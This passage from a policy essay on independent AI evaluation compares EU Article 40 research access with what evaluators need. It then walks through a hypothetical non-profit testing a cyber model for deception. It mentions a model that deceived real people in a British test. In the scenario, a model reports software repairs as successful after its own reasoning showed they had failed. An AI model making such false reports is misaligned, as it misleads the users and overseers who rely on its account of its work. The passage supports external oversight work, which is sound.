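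Article 40's limited grounds for refusal and its duty to publish would suit AI evaluation well, but other parts of it would not. Unlike a dataset, a model can act, as Mythos 5 did when it deceived real people during a British test. Evaluators may also need computing power, engineers' help and a special version of the model, not just a copy of existing records.

An AI scheme would also have to work faster than Article 40, under which regulators vet researchers for one project at a time. A three-month procedure would be useless before a release, and Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about two months. The scheme would have to vet organisations in advance and then approve each project within days. Above all, platforms must comply with Article 40, whereas every AI developer could turn away an evaluator that the AI Office had certified.

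### A hypothetical application

Suppose a ten-person European non-profit with a budget of $1.2 million a year wants to test a restricted cyber model for deception by checking whether it reports having repaired software flaws when it hasn't.

The developer's cyber scheme does not list safety evaluation as a purpose. But the developer has signed the Code of Practice and sells the model to approved European customers, so the group applies under the Code's measure for models already on the market. The group sends a test plan, two published studies of open models and a list of its funders.

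The developer finds two possible conflicts. Another AI company provided $150,000 of the group's income last year, or 12.5%. That is below a 15% limit but above a 10% one. No binding limit exists, so the group discloses the payment and continues. One of the group's four technical staff also left the developer eight months ago. The group gives this person no part in the conclusions, which leaves three technical staff to work on them.

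The developer could refuse at this point, and the group could only complain to the AI Office. Under a rule like Article 40, the group would already have a regulator's decision.

The developer accepts. It provides raw chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, both of which the Code mentions, and agrees to fine-tuning. It refuses to share activations, but offers to run the group's probe itself and send back the scores. The group states in its report that it can't confirm the developer ran the probe correctly. METR was similarly open about its test of o3, which the Future of Life Institute notes was run with "limited access to information about the model".

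The agreement fixes the model version and gives the group 20 business days. The model works on copies of real programs in an isolated network, and someone watches every run live. The developer lends the group laptops and security keys. Access is free, but staff time costs money. By *Frontier AI Auditing*'s estimate for AAL-1, the project would cost a quarter to a half of the group's annual budget, so a foundation pays for it.

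The group completes 4,000 runs at 200 a day. In 12 of them, or 0.3%, the model reports success on a repair that doesn't work. The developer replies that these may be honest mistakes, but in seven cases the model's reasoning shows that it had seen the repair fail before it reported success. The group publishes both numbers because only the seven are good evidence of deception.

The developer says the rate is commercially sensitive and asks the group to remove it from the report, along with details of an unrepaired flaw in one of the programs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends arbitration for such disputes, and the agreement provides for it. The arbitrator rules that the rate can stay in the report but the details of the flaw must be left out until the program's maintainers have fixed it.

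The group's accounts expire on the last day of testing, and a third party holds its notes in case the developer later disputes the findings. After retraining the model, the developer reopens access for three days, enough for 600 runs, and the group sees no false reports. This is weak evidence of a fix, because if the rate were still 0.3%, there would be a 16% chance of seeing none.

The report identifies the exact version tested and the conditions under which its findings hold, as *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends. Two months later, the developer replaces the model, so the findings no longer describe the one customers are using, and the group has to apply again.
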